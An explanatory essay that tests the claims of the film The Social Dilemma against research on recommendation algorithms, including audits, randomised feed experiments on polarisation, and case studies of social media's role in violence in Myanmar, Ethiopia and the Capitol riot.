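Chaslot says in the film that YouTube's algorithm looks for a few powerful "rabbit holes" and repeatedly recommends the one closest to a viewer's interests. He adds that it recommended the flat-Earth theory hundreds of millions of times. YouTube makes many billions of recommendations, so that number alone does not show that the algorithm favoured the theory, and it does not measure how often people watched the recommended videos. Chaslot left Google in 2013, so he learned about later recommendations by collecting them from outside the company.

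Early audits of YouTube's recommendations disagreed. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), Ribeiro and colleagues showed that users could reach extremist content by following recommendations, while Ledwich and Zaitsev found that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over fringe channels. Both teams collected recommendations without real viewers' histories, so they could map the available paths but not measure how many people followed them.

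In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as flat-Earth videos. Chaslot, Marc Faddoul and Hany Farid tested the results by collecting the videos that YouTube recommended after clips from more than a thousand popular news and information channels. In 2020 they reported that conspiracy videos had become about 40% less common among the recommendations than before the announcement, though the initial drop had been even bigger. Chaslot had therefore helped to show that the algorithm was improving before *The Social Dilemma*, in which he appears, reached Netflix with its warning about it.

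The best evidence about ordinary viewers comes from browsing records. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) studied the records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Few of them watched far-right videos, and those who did often arrived from outside YouTube or viewed similar content elsewhere on the web. Contrary to the rabbit-hole theory, viewers did not tend to move to more extreme videos as a session went on. The records cover three years before YouTube's changes, so the changes cannot fully explain the result. Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) found that viewers of extremist channels were mostly people who already felt strong racial or gender resentment, and often reached the channels through subscriptions and links on other sites.

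Even browsing records cannot show what someone would have watched without their own preferences. Hosseinmardi's team (2024) tested this with "counterfactual bots". Several bots first watch the same videos in the same order as a real person. One then continues to copy that person's choices, while the others follow YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first one. On average, the rule-following bots ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the copying bot watched, the opposite of what would be expected if the algorithm were pulling people towards extremes. The difference was biggest for the heaviest viewers of partisan material, which suggests that, at least since 2019, their viewing has been more partisan than recommendations alone would have made it.

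Some risk remains. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 test accounts and followed the chains of recommendations each received. Conspiracy, alt-right and similar channels never made up more than 2.5% of the recommendations, but their share grew along the chain, especially for the most right-wing accounts, and more than a third of accounts encountered at least one such channel. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, notes that researchers have done most of this work in the United States, where a two-party system makes it easy to place channels on a single scale from left to right.

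The evidence is consistent with a recommender that readily shows extreme videos to people who look for them and occasionally shows one to someone else. It does not support the idea that ordinary American viewers usually go down the rabbit hole Chaslot describes.

### Facebook's 64%

The researcher Renée DiResta says in the film that Facebook suggested groups about Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about child trafficking at a Washington pizzeria, to people who had never searched for it. The figure people usually cite for this kind of recommendation comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, which Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman revealed in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2020. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", particularly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover", and "our recommendation systems grow the problem."

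The 64% figure is often misquoted as the share of *people* in extremist groups whom the algorithm put there. It counts joins, so somebody who accepts ten suggestions counts ten times. It doesn't show how many joins there were, or how many of these people would have found the groups through friends or a search. It also lacks a baseline. If 64% of joins to gardening groups came from recommendations too, then the tools would have been promoting groups in general, not extremist ones in particular.

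Even so, it is some of the strongest evidence for the film's view of recommendations. Facebook could see how each person arrived, which outsiders cannot, and its staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem their employer had caused. A tool that promotes all groups equally still helps extremists find each other. The company could also reduce the problem. It stopped recommending political groups to Americans before the 2020 election, and in January 2021 it said it would make this change permanent and extend it worldwide.

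### How few people see most of it

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Ceren Budak and colleagues argue from earlier research that the average person sees little false and inflammatory content, less than public debate suggests, and that most exposure is among a narrow fringe who are strongly motivated to seek it out. Nir Grinberg and colleagues, for example, matched about 16,000 Twitter accounts to American voter records and studied what the account holders could have seen during the 2016 election. In this sample, 1% of people accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news sources, and 0.1% accounted for nearly 80% of the sharing.

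In the film, Harris fears a society that cannot agree on what is true. False posts could cause that directly only if they reached a large part of the population. In the United States, where researchers have measured this best, they mostly don't. Some of the damage could be indirect, if politicians and journalists pay attention to the fringe and repeat what it says, but showing that would require evidence other than exposure figures.

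Violence is different because it takes few people. One man carried a gun into the Pizzagate restaurant, and if recommendations drew only 0.1% of Facebook's roughly two billion users into extremist material, that would be two million people. An average from the United States may also be a poor guide to a country such as Myanmar, where Facebook has few moderators who speak the language. Budak and colleagues call for more research outside North America and Western Europe.

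### What outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers see only part of what platforms do, so neither low averages nor alarming audits settle the matter. Researchers can record the posts that appear in a feed, but usually not the hundreds of other posts the algorithm considered and did not select, so they struggle to separate what it promoted from what was available. They also cannot rerun the system for the same person with one weight changed. Publishing the code only partly helps. Li and Gao had X's code but not its internal logs, so they had to simulate its users.

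The people in these studies are also a select group. Gauthier and colleagues recruited thousands of X users, but recorded feeds only from those willing to install a Chrome extension on a desktop computer, 784 before the experiment and 599 after it. Phone app feeds are harder to capture, and private groups are harder still. Test accounts avoid the recruitment problem, but researchers cannot use them to determine how many real people have similar feeds. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) advises outside auditors to report only "bounded, correlational conclusions" unless a platform cooperates.

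Platforms have the missing records, including what every user saw, for how long, and how they reached it. They also choose which findings to publish. Twitter released a study showing that its algorithm favoured the right. The public learned of Facebook's 64% figure only through a leak four years later.

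## Randomised experiments: what feeds do to beliefs and hostility

Audits can show that a feed contains angry posts, but not that the posts make anyone angrier, since people who see a lot of hostile material may already have been hostile. Randomised experiments can test this. Researchers change the feeds of a randomly chosen group, leave everyone else's alone, and later ask both groups the same questions. Because the groups were chosen at random, any difference in their answers that is too big to be due to chance must come from the change.

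Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, or dislike of people on the other political side. This is the closest researchers have come to measuring the social damage Harris describes. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some studies report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Someone in the middle of a group who moves up by 0.1 standard deviations overtakes about 4% of the others.

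### Meta's 2020 election experiments

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with 17 outside academics. They took no money from the company and had the final say on the analysis and the text, and Meta could not stop them publishing. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's rapporteur, Michael Wagner, who called the studies rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

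Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, starting in late September. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with the chronological feed spent far less time on the platforms, and some moved to TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts in their feeds fell by almost half, which is consistent with the audits of X, where ranking also made feeds more hostile. But the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, so Facebook's algorithm had been showing people less from those sources. Affective polarisation, divisions over policy and knowledge of the news ended up similar to those of people who kept the algorithmic feed.

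Guess also led an experiment on reshared posts, among which Facebook's own researchers had found misinformation and violent content to be especially common. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), the team removed all reshares from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Removing reshares had no detectable effect on their polarisation, their belief in the legitimacy of the election or their support for political violence. Within the sample, they knew less about the news, because reshares had brought them reliable reporting as well as rumours.

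*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the kind of echo chamber that McNamee describes in the film. Over the same three months, the researchers moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants. These people saw 92 such posts on a typical day instead of 143, but became more likely to click on or respond to the ones they still saw. There was no measurable change in any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, which included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

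Part of the explanation may be that most of what people see on Facebook is not about politics. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw, and news made up 6.7%. Nyhan and colleagues add that Facebook is only one of people's sources of information, and that it is hard to change anyone's mind during a bitter presidential campaign.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of removing the feed altogether. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to do so for one week. The five extra weeks without Facebook or Instagram had effects close to zero on affective polarisation, divisions over policy, faith in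 the election and turnout. People without Facebook may have been less likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

The participants were unusual. Meta sent 10.6 million invitations to Facebook users, and only 52,821, or one in 200, agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate. The results exclude anyone unwilling to leave Facebook for $150, and those may be the people it affects most.

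Deactivation experiments in other years have not always found the same effect on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues note that when researchers paid Americans to leave Facebook in 2018, polarisation fell. Results are more consistent for other outcomes. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* pools the results of its trial during the 2022 French presidential election with earlier ones and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. People who leave also tend to know less about current events.

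Leaving Facebook may nevertheless protect people from some falsehoods. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) report in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* that people who had deactivated their accounts in the 2020 trial were modestly less likely to believe three false claims. In their own observational study, they followed panels of Americans through the 2020 election and the pandemic, and tracked the devices of those who agreed. Heavier use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial provides, and time spent on a platform is a crude measure of what someone saw there.

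### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Facebook was running a modified algorithm for much of the 2020 study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the company had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. Using a different dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period from election day, 3 November, to March. This period overlapped with more than half of the experiment.

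This matters because Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with the ranked one, and found that untrustworthy sources took up 40.9% less of the ranked feed. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 of the chronological feed's share, which is 22% lower instead of 41%. This correction is rough, since the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the dates don't match exactly. It suggests that Facebook's ordinary ranking also reduced unreliable sources, but perhaps only half as much as the published figure implies.

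The emergency changes are less of a problem for the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, because both groups had ranked feeds and the changes presumably applied equally to both. But these experiments ran while Facebook was working unusually hard to suppress falsehoods, and its ordinary feed might do more harm. Outsiders can't check, because Facebook has not published the dates and effects of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could adjust its algorithm to look better.

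### Moving hostile posts on X

Researchers have since found ways to experiment on feeds without a platform's help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as contempt for the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

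The study followed 1,256 American X users for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds changed for the last seven. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. Afterwards they rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a second experiment, the extension added about 11 hostile posts a day, and participants' ratings became 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling in the first experiment and more in the second, but these effects had gone by the final survey.

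This is good evidence that hostile posts make people more hostile. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so they were probably not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. However, the experiment compared X's algorithm with a version the researchers had altered, so it doesn't show how much hostility X adds compared with a chronological feed. The intervals also include effects close to zero.

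Stanford University (2025) described the improvement as equal to about three years of change in Americans' attitudes. The comparison makes two degrees out of 100 sound like a lot. It also holds only if the effect, which was measured the day after the experiment, would last as the national trend has.

A longer trial, with 9,386 American participants, found an effect of similar size. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms that might reduce division, three chosen from entries to a competition and two designed by the researchers. Between September 2024 and February 2025, the algorithms altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. On average, they narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, because people became slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly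 cooler towards their own side. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle past about 1% of the others.

Two of the five algorithms had statistically significant effects on their own. One promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added stories from 95 credible news organisations with varied politics. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. But the researchers found no effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

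The algorithms' effect on business, measured by time spent, was mixed. Each day, people spent 22 seconds less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If the X result holds up, the platform could make its users a little less hostile without reducing the time they spend there.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

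Switching to the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Some 41% of those who switched did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of the change was among Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly moved.

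Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed which accounts people followed. New users of the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds if they had gone back to chronological order. The researchers could check followed accounts for a smaller sample. In that sample, people who had switched the algorithm on had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched.

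People who had chosen the chronological feed were also slightly older and better educated than those who hadn't, and used X more for news. The researchers adjusted for such differences and the results held, but they couldn't adjust for personality. People who want control over their feed might react differently to an algorithm.

Affective polarisation did not change in either direction. The experiment therefore shows that an algorithm can, within seven weeks, influence what people think about a war or a prosecution, but it provides no evidence that the algorithm makes them hate their opponents more.

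### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Length | Change | Effect on dislike of the other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | 3 months | Chronological feed | None detected |
| Princeton SPIA | 23,000 | 3 months | No reshares | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
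| Allcott and colleagues | 35,442 | 5 extra weeks | No Facebook or no Instagram | Close to zero |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 | 7 days | Far fewer, or more, hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five new algorithms | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Algorithm on or off | None detected |

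The experiments that reduced hostility targeted the content most likely to cause or relieve it. Piccardi and colleagues removed about ten hostile posts from every hundred that people saw. The Meta experiments removed far fewer. Reducing like-minded sources cut uncivil posts only from 3.2% of views to 2.8%. If the chronological feed halved a share of about 3%, it removed one or two posts in a hundred, while adding posts from untrustworthy sources. These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies defined hostility and incivility differently. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that a chronological feed also does nothing to limit people who post constantly. Finding no effect from swapping one flawed feed for another does not show that both are harmless.

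The choice of platform probably matters too. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose X feeds were at least 5% political, and on average about a third of the posts they saw were about politics or social issues. A change to political posts will affect them more than it affects the median Facebook user, whose feed was 7% political.

Timing may explain some of the rest, because any damage might already have happened by autumn 2020. Most participants had used Facebook for years by then, and affective polarisation among American voters was at a record high. Matthew Gentzkow, who led the deactivation study with Hunt Allcott, says in *Facebook went away. Political divides didn’t budge*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, that platforms may have contributed to polarisation earlier even if they had little influence in the weeks before the 2020 vote.

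The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues makes that explanation more plausible for political opinions, since switching X's algorithm on changed them and switching it off did not reverse the change. But if the Meta studies missed an effect on hostility for this reason, switching X's algorithm on should have made people more hostile, and it did not. Seven weeks may have been too short, or Facebook may differ from X, but these are guesses.

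Sample size is a less convincing explanation. Nyhan and colleagues' general limit of 0.12 standard deviations is too high to rule out an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found, but they calculated that they could have detected an effect of 0.019 on affective polarisation. If reducing like-minded sources had an effect similar to the one Stray and colleagues found, it would probably have shown up.

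Overall, these trials support a modest version of the film's claim. Hostile posts make people a little more hostile, and a platform that demoted such posts could reverse a little of the damage. Stray and colleagues estimate that the gap in Americans' ratings of the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or about 24 degrees in total, and their algorithms narrowed it by 1.5 degrees.

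### Small effects on very many people

A small effect can still do serious harm if enough people experience it. The total depends on how many people see each post and how much it affects each of them:

total harm = sum over all posts of (number of views × harm per view)

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, used this approach to study COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how vaccine stories changed readers' intentions to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook, and combined these predictions with the number of views the links received.

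Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged stories that raised doubts about vaccines, but few people saw the flagged ones. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that one *Chicago Tribune* article reached more than 50 million Facebook users, over 20% of the platform's US users. The article said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine and that officials were investigating why. It had more than six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined.

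In total, the unflagged stories did 46 times as much harm to vaccination intentions as the flagged ones, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. Because the unflagged stories did less harm per view, they must have had more than 46 times as many views. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers estimated that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the vaccine-sceptical content.

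This supports the film's warning that social media can do harm on a large scale, but not its emphasis on falsehoods, because the most damaging material was largely accurate and some of it came from an established newspaper. The study didn't compare Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed, so we can't tell from it how much of the harm the ranking caused. It also relies on what people in experiments said they intended to do, which is an imperfect guide to what Facebook users did.

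Vaccination is a yes-or-no decision, so a slight change in average willingness makes some people decide differently, and each of those decisions matters. It is less clear how to add up small changes in polarisation. If every American became 1.5 degrees colder towards the other party, the national average would still be only 1.5 degrees colder. That would be a disaster only if it pushed some people or institutions past a point where they behave differently.

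### What trials on individuals cannot test

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals in a society that otherwise stayed the same. Suppose that a person's hostility depends partly on their own feed and partly on everyone else's:

hostility = a × hostile posts in my feed + b × hostile posts in other people's feeds

An experiment that changes some people's feeds measures only a, the effect per post of what a person sees in their own feed. The effect of what everyone else sees, b, is the same for both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Someone who deactivates Facebook, for example, still talks to friends who use it, watches news that covers what went viral there, and votes for politicians who campaign on it. If Facebook changed its algorithm for everyone, the effect per post would be a + b.

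There are reasons to think b is not zero. When Polish parties made their posts more negative to suit Facebook's ranking, they presumably exposed all voters to harsher politics, including those without an account. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the algorithm for everyone would reduce polarisation by more than they measured, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to it. This is reasonable, but it is still a prediction, and the effect could also run the other way if, for instance, visible hostility led companies, journalists or voters to resist it.

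The trials also cannot measure effects over decades. Harris and Lanier worry about people who spend much of their lives on these platforms, but the longest experiment lasted six months. Some evidence suggests that the effects do not build up steadily. Stray's six-month trial did not find a larger effect than Piccardi's seven-day trial, although the two trials changed different things, and Nyhan and colleagues found that the effect of their change did not depend on how long someone had used Facebook. But the accounts that X's algorithm led people to follow stayed in their feeds, and each could influence what they followed next. To settle this, a trial would have to keep some people off social media for many years, and they would still live among people who use it.

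Finally, an average can hide rare but extreme reactions. If a feed drove one user in 100,000 to violence, a trial with 23,000 people would probably include no such user, and its average would barely move if it did. The same rate would mean about 2,300 such users among the 231 million people who used Facebook each month in the United States in late 2020.

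## Case reports and natural experiments: social media and violence

To learn about the few people who turn violent, researchers study outbreaks of violence. Some reconstruct a single outbreak from posts, company documents and witnesses. This can show how people used a platform, but rarely what would have happened without it. Others look for natural experiments, in which an accident such as an internet outage changes who is exposed to social media. Natural experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but the ones on social media cover hate crimes, not mass killing.

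### Myanmar in 2017

The film's gravest example is Myanmar, where Facebook and the internet arrived at almost the same time. In *Facebooking in Myanmar*, Kyaw (2019) puts the number of internet users at 500,000 in 2011 and 21 million in January 2019, all of them active on Facebook. The government also made official announcements on Facebook, which encouraged people with little experience of the internet to treat the site as a reliable source.

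On 25 August 2017, militants from the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, attacked government forces. Myanmar's army responded with what it called clearance operations in the western state of Rakhine. Soldiers killed and raped civilians and burned down hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 people, over 80% of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, fled to Bangladesh, according to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that more than 10,000 people had died and called for military leaders to be investigated for genocide.

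The mission's chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). The mission's final report that September used a milder word, "significant". The mission concluded that hate speech had helped create a climate in which people were more receptive to calls for violence, and asked for an independent study of how far Facebook posts had led to attacks.

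Facebook could have contributed to violence by hosting incitement, by failing to remove it, or by recommending it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. Only recommending it counts as amplification in the film's sense.

### The army's hidden pages

The evidence that Facebook hosted incitement in Myanmar is overwhelming. In October 2018 the *New York Times* reported that as many as 700 military personnel had worked shifts on a secret propaganda operation. They built large followings for pages with no visible link to the army, then filled the pages with false stories and hatred. In response, Facebook removed pages on entertainment, beauty and similar subjects that had about 1.35 million followers in total.

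UN investigators later confirmed much of this from the pages. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, 2024) analysed content from July to December 2017 on 43 pages that Facebook removed in 2018. The pages often shared administrators and published the same material within minutes. Some posts came from the same internet addresses that the military used. In *Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign and Myanmar Authorities’ Failure* (2024), Nicholas Koumjian, the mechanism's head, reported more than 10,000 hateful posts, or over 50 a day. One post drew more than 200 comments calling for people to shoot, kill or permanently expel Rohingya.

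These findings show who wrote the posts, but not how many people saw them or why. A page's followers could also have received its posts in a chronological feed. The army had practiced psychological warfare for decades before it used Facebook, so it would presumably have spread the same message by other means. It might have reached fewer people or been less convincing, because an army newspaper hides the source less well than a celebrity fan page does.

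### Years of unanswered warnings

Facebook's failure to moderate is almost as well documented, and the company has admitted it. In July 2014, a viral post falsely accused two Muslim men of raping a Buddhist girl in Mandalay, and the riots that followed led the authorities to block Facebook temporarily. At the time, the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar, based in Dublin. Local activists kept warning the company until 2017, and several travelled to its California headquarters to do so. The UN mission repeatedly reported a post that had led commenters to call for a man's death, and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective".

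Facebook paid Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. Facebook's Alex Warofka (2018) announced the results in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* and accepted that "we weren't doing enough" before 2018. When he wrote, the company had 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages. In the third quarter of 2018, it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech, 63% of which it had found before anyone reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017.

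Those percentages describe only the hate speech that Facebook caught. An internal document from 2019, quoted by Amnesty International, estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the platform worldwide. The problem has continued despite the company's promises. Human Rights Myanmar, a monitoring group, recently tracked hateful posts on Facebook and found that the company deleted half of them but left most of the rest online, even after the group reported them and appealed.

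Better moderation would probably have saved some lives, at least in cases like Mandalay, where one false story set off a riot. Its likely effect in Rakhine is harder to judge, because the US State Department concluded that the army had planned and coordinated its operations well, and soldiers acting under orders do not need to be persuaded by Facebook posts.

### What the algorithm recommended

Amnesty International goes further than the UN, arguing that Facebook's algorithms "proactively amplified" incitement against the Rohingya. Chris Sidoti, a member of the UN mission, told Amnesty that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked, so its findings neither support nor contradict Amnesty's claim. Amnesty also criticises BSR for leaving the algorithms out of its assessment.

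The clearest example from before the violence is a set of cartoon stickers that Facebook released after the Mandalay riots for a local peace campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech". People posted the stickers under hateful posts as a gentle rebuke. According to activists, the ranking system treated each sticker as a sign that someone had enjoyed the post, and showed the post to more people. This is the same mechanism as in the worked example of the calm and angry posts, where any reaction can raise a post's score. But the activists were describing what they noticed and had no access to Facebook's records.

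An aid worker who lived in Myanmar told Amnesty that in 2017 the most inflammatory posts and comments got the most prominence, and that no one saw the people calling for calm. In 2018, the researcher Victoire Rio found that the army and radical Buddhist groups used clickbait headlines and asked directly for likes and shares, evidently believing that engagement would extend their reach. They may have been right, but clickbait can also attract readers in a chronological feed.

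The best data are from 2020, three years too late to cover the violence. Facebook staff investigated a video by U Wirathu, a monk notorious for inciting hatred of Muslims, and found that over 70% of its views came from "chaining", in which Facebook automatically plays another video when one ends. Facebook had supposedly banned Wirathu in 2018. The document reporting this figure also attributes 53% of all video time in Myanmar to chaining. The comparison is rough because one percentage counts views and the other counts time, but it suggests that the algorithm promoted the video only somewhat more than videos in general.

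Ranking therefore probably increased people's exposure to incitement in 2017, though this has not been proven. Facebook's shift towards comments and reshares cannot be the cause, because Zuckerberg announced it in January 2018, more than four months after the army's campaign began. Amnesty also cites the 64% figure for extremist group joins, but that figure was not about Myanmar. When Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms promoting hatred, Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits.

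### Did Facebook change what people did?

Showing that people saw incitement is easier than showing that it changed their behaviour. In Myanmar, many people already hated the Rohingya. New America's *How Much Is Facebook Really to Blame for Ethnic Cleansing in Myanmar?* points out that the mainstream there was already deeply racist, so Facebook was not carrying fringe views into it. The political scientists Samet, Arriola and Matanock (2025), in *Social Media Alone Isn’t Making Us More Intolerant*, also use evidence from Myanmar to question whether social media was making its users less tolerant. They think malicious people's use of a platform is probably more dangerous than its effect on users' attitudes.

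Matt Schissler, who worked with local organisations in Myanmar, argues in a 2024 article in the *Journal of Genocide Research* that Facebook could contribute to genocide in ways other than increasing hatred. People who organise a genocide also have to deal with members of their own group who might object or help the victims. In his account, Facebook changed how the majority policed itself, because it made threats public. For example, the UN mission reported a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with the mission, and people shared it more than 1,000 times. Anyone who read the comments could see what might happen to them if they cooperated too.

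If Schissler is right, a survey of attitudes could miss the most important effect. A Buddhist shopkeeper might feel no more hostile to Muslims than before and still decide to keep quiet. But nobody has measured how many people Facebook silenced, or shown whether their objections would have made any difference to an army willing to kill thousands.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2018), in *Facebook's Role in the Genocide in Myanmar*, gives another reason why Facebook's share of the blame is hard to determine. Researchers told the *New York Times* that about two-thirds of the hate speech on Facebook in Myanmar began with the military, but some of the people who posted the rest may have done so only because the military's propaganda had encouraged them. Douek adds that Facebook also gave journalists and businesses a valuable way to communicate in a country whose authorities tolerated little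 criticism, so it is not obvious that Myanmar would have been better off without it.

### The Rohingya lawsuits

The courts have not settled the question either. In late 2021 Rohingya refugees sued Meta in the United States for $150 billion. A district court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline. On 28 April 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal, but under Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what their users publish. Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, quotes the judges as saying that "matching users with content is publishing conduct", even when the user did not ask for the content.

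All three judges nevertheless wanted a larger panel of the court to reconsider how broadly it reads that law. The plaintiffs asked for this rehearing, and Meta opposed it. As of 1 November, the Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* (2026), which lists cases before larger panels, did not include the case. Rohingya refugees have also brought 17 actions against Meta in the Irish High Court, according to Business Post's *Rohingya refugees move to have claims against Meta heard in Irish court*.

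Another American case concerned the 2015 murder of nine Black worshippers at a church in Charleston. The plaintiff argued that Facebook had made the killer's views more extreme. According to MediaPost's *SCOTUS Won't Revive Claims Against Meta Over Church Shooting*, the appeal judges said that even without Section 230, her allegations would not show that Facebook had caused the shooting. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

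### Ethiopia, the Capitol and Southport

One killing in Ethiopia has an unusually direct connection to Facebook posts. During the civil war that began in the Tigray region in 2020, posts named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and accused him of supporting rebels. Gunmen killed him outside his home in November 2021. His son says he reported the posts to Facebook, which did not act in time. In December 2022 the son and others sued Meta in Kenya, where a contractor's staff moderated Facebook posts from much of the region. The High Court ruled in April 2025 that it could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta is liable. The posts may have helped the killers choose and find Meareg even if they made nobody more hateful, and experiments on attitudes would not detect that effect.

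The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 shows how quickly a platform can gather people. A Facebook group called Stop the Steal gained more than 300,000 members within about a day of the 2020 election before the company removed it. An internal Facebook report, which BuzzFeed News published in 2021, attributed much of the growth to a very small number of members who sent huge numbers of invitations. Trump also did not need an algorithm to reach people when he invited them to Washington in a tweet, since he had about 88 million followers. Facebook's emergency measures against false claims of fraud, introduced before the riot, were not enough to prevent it.

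Platforms have since paid money for removing Trump, but not for hosting the people who organised the attack. Google agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his YouTube suspension, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting*.

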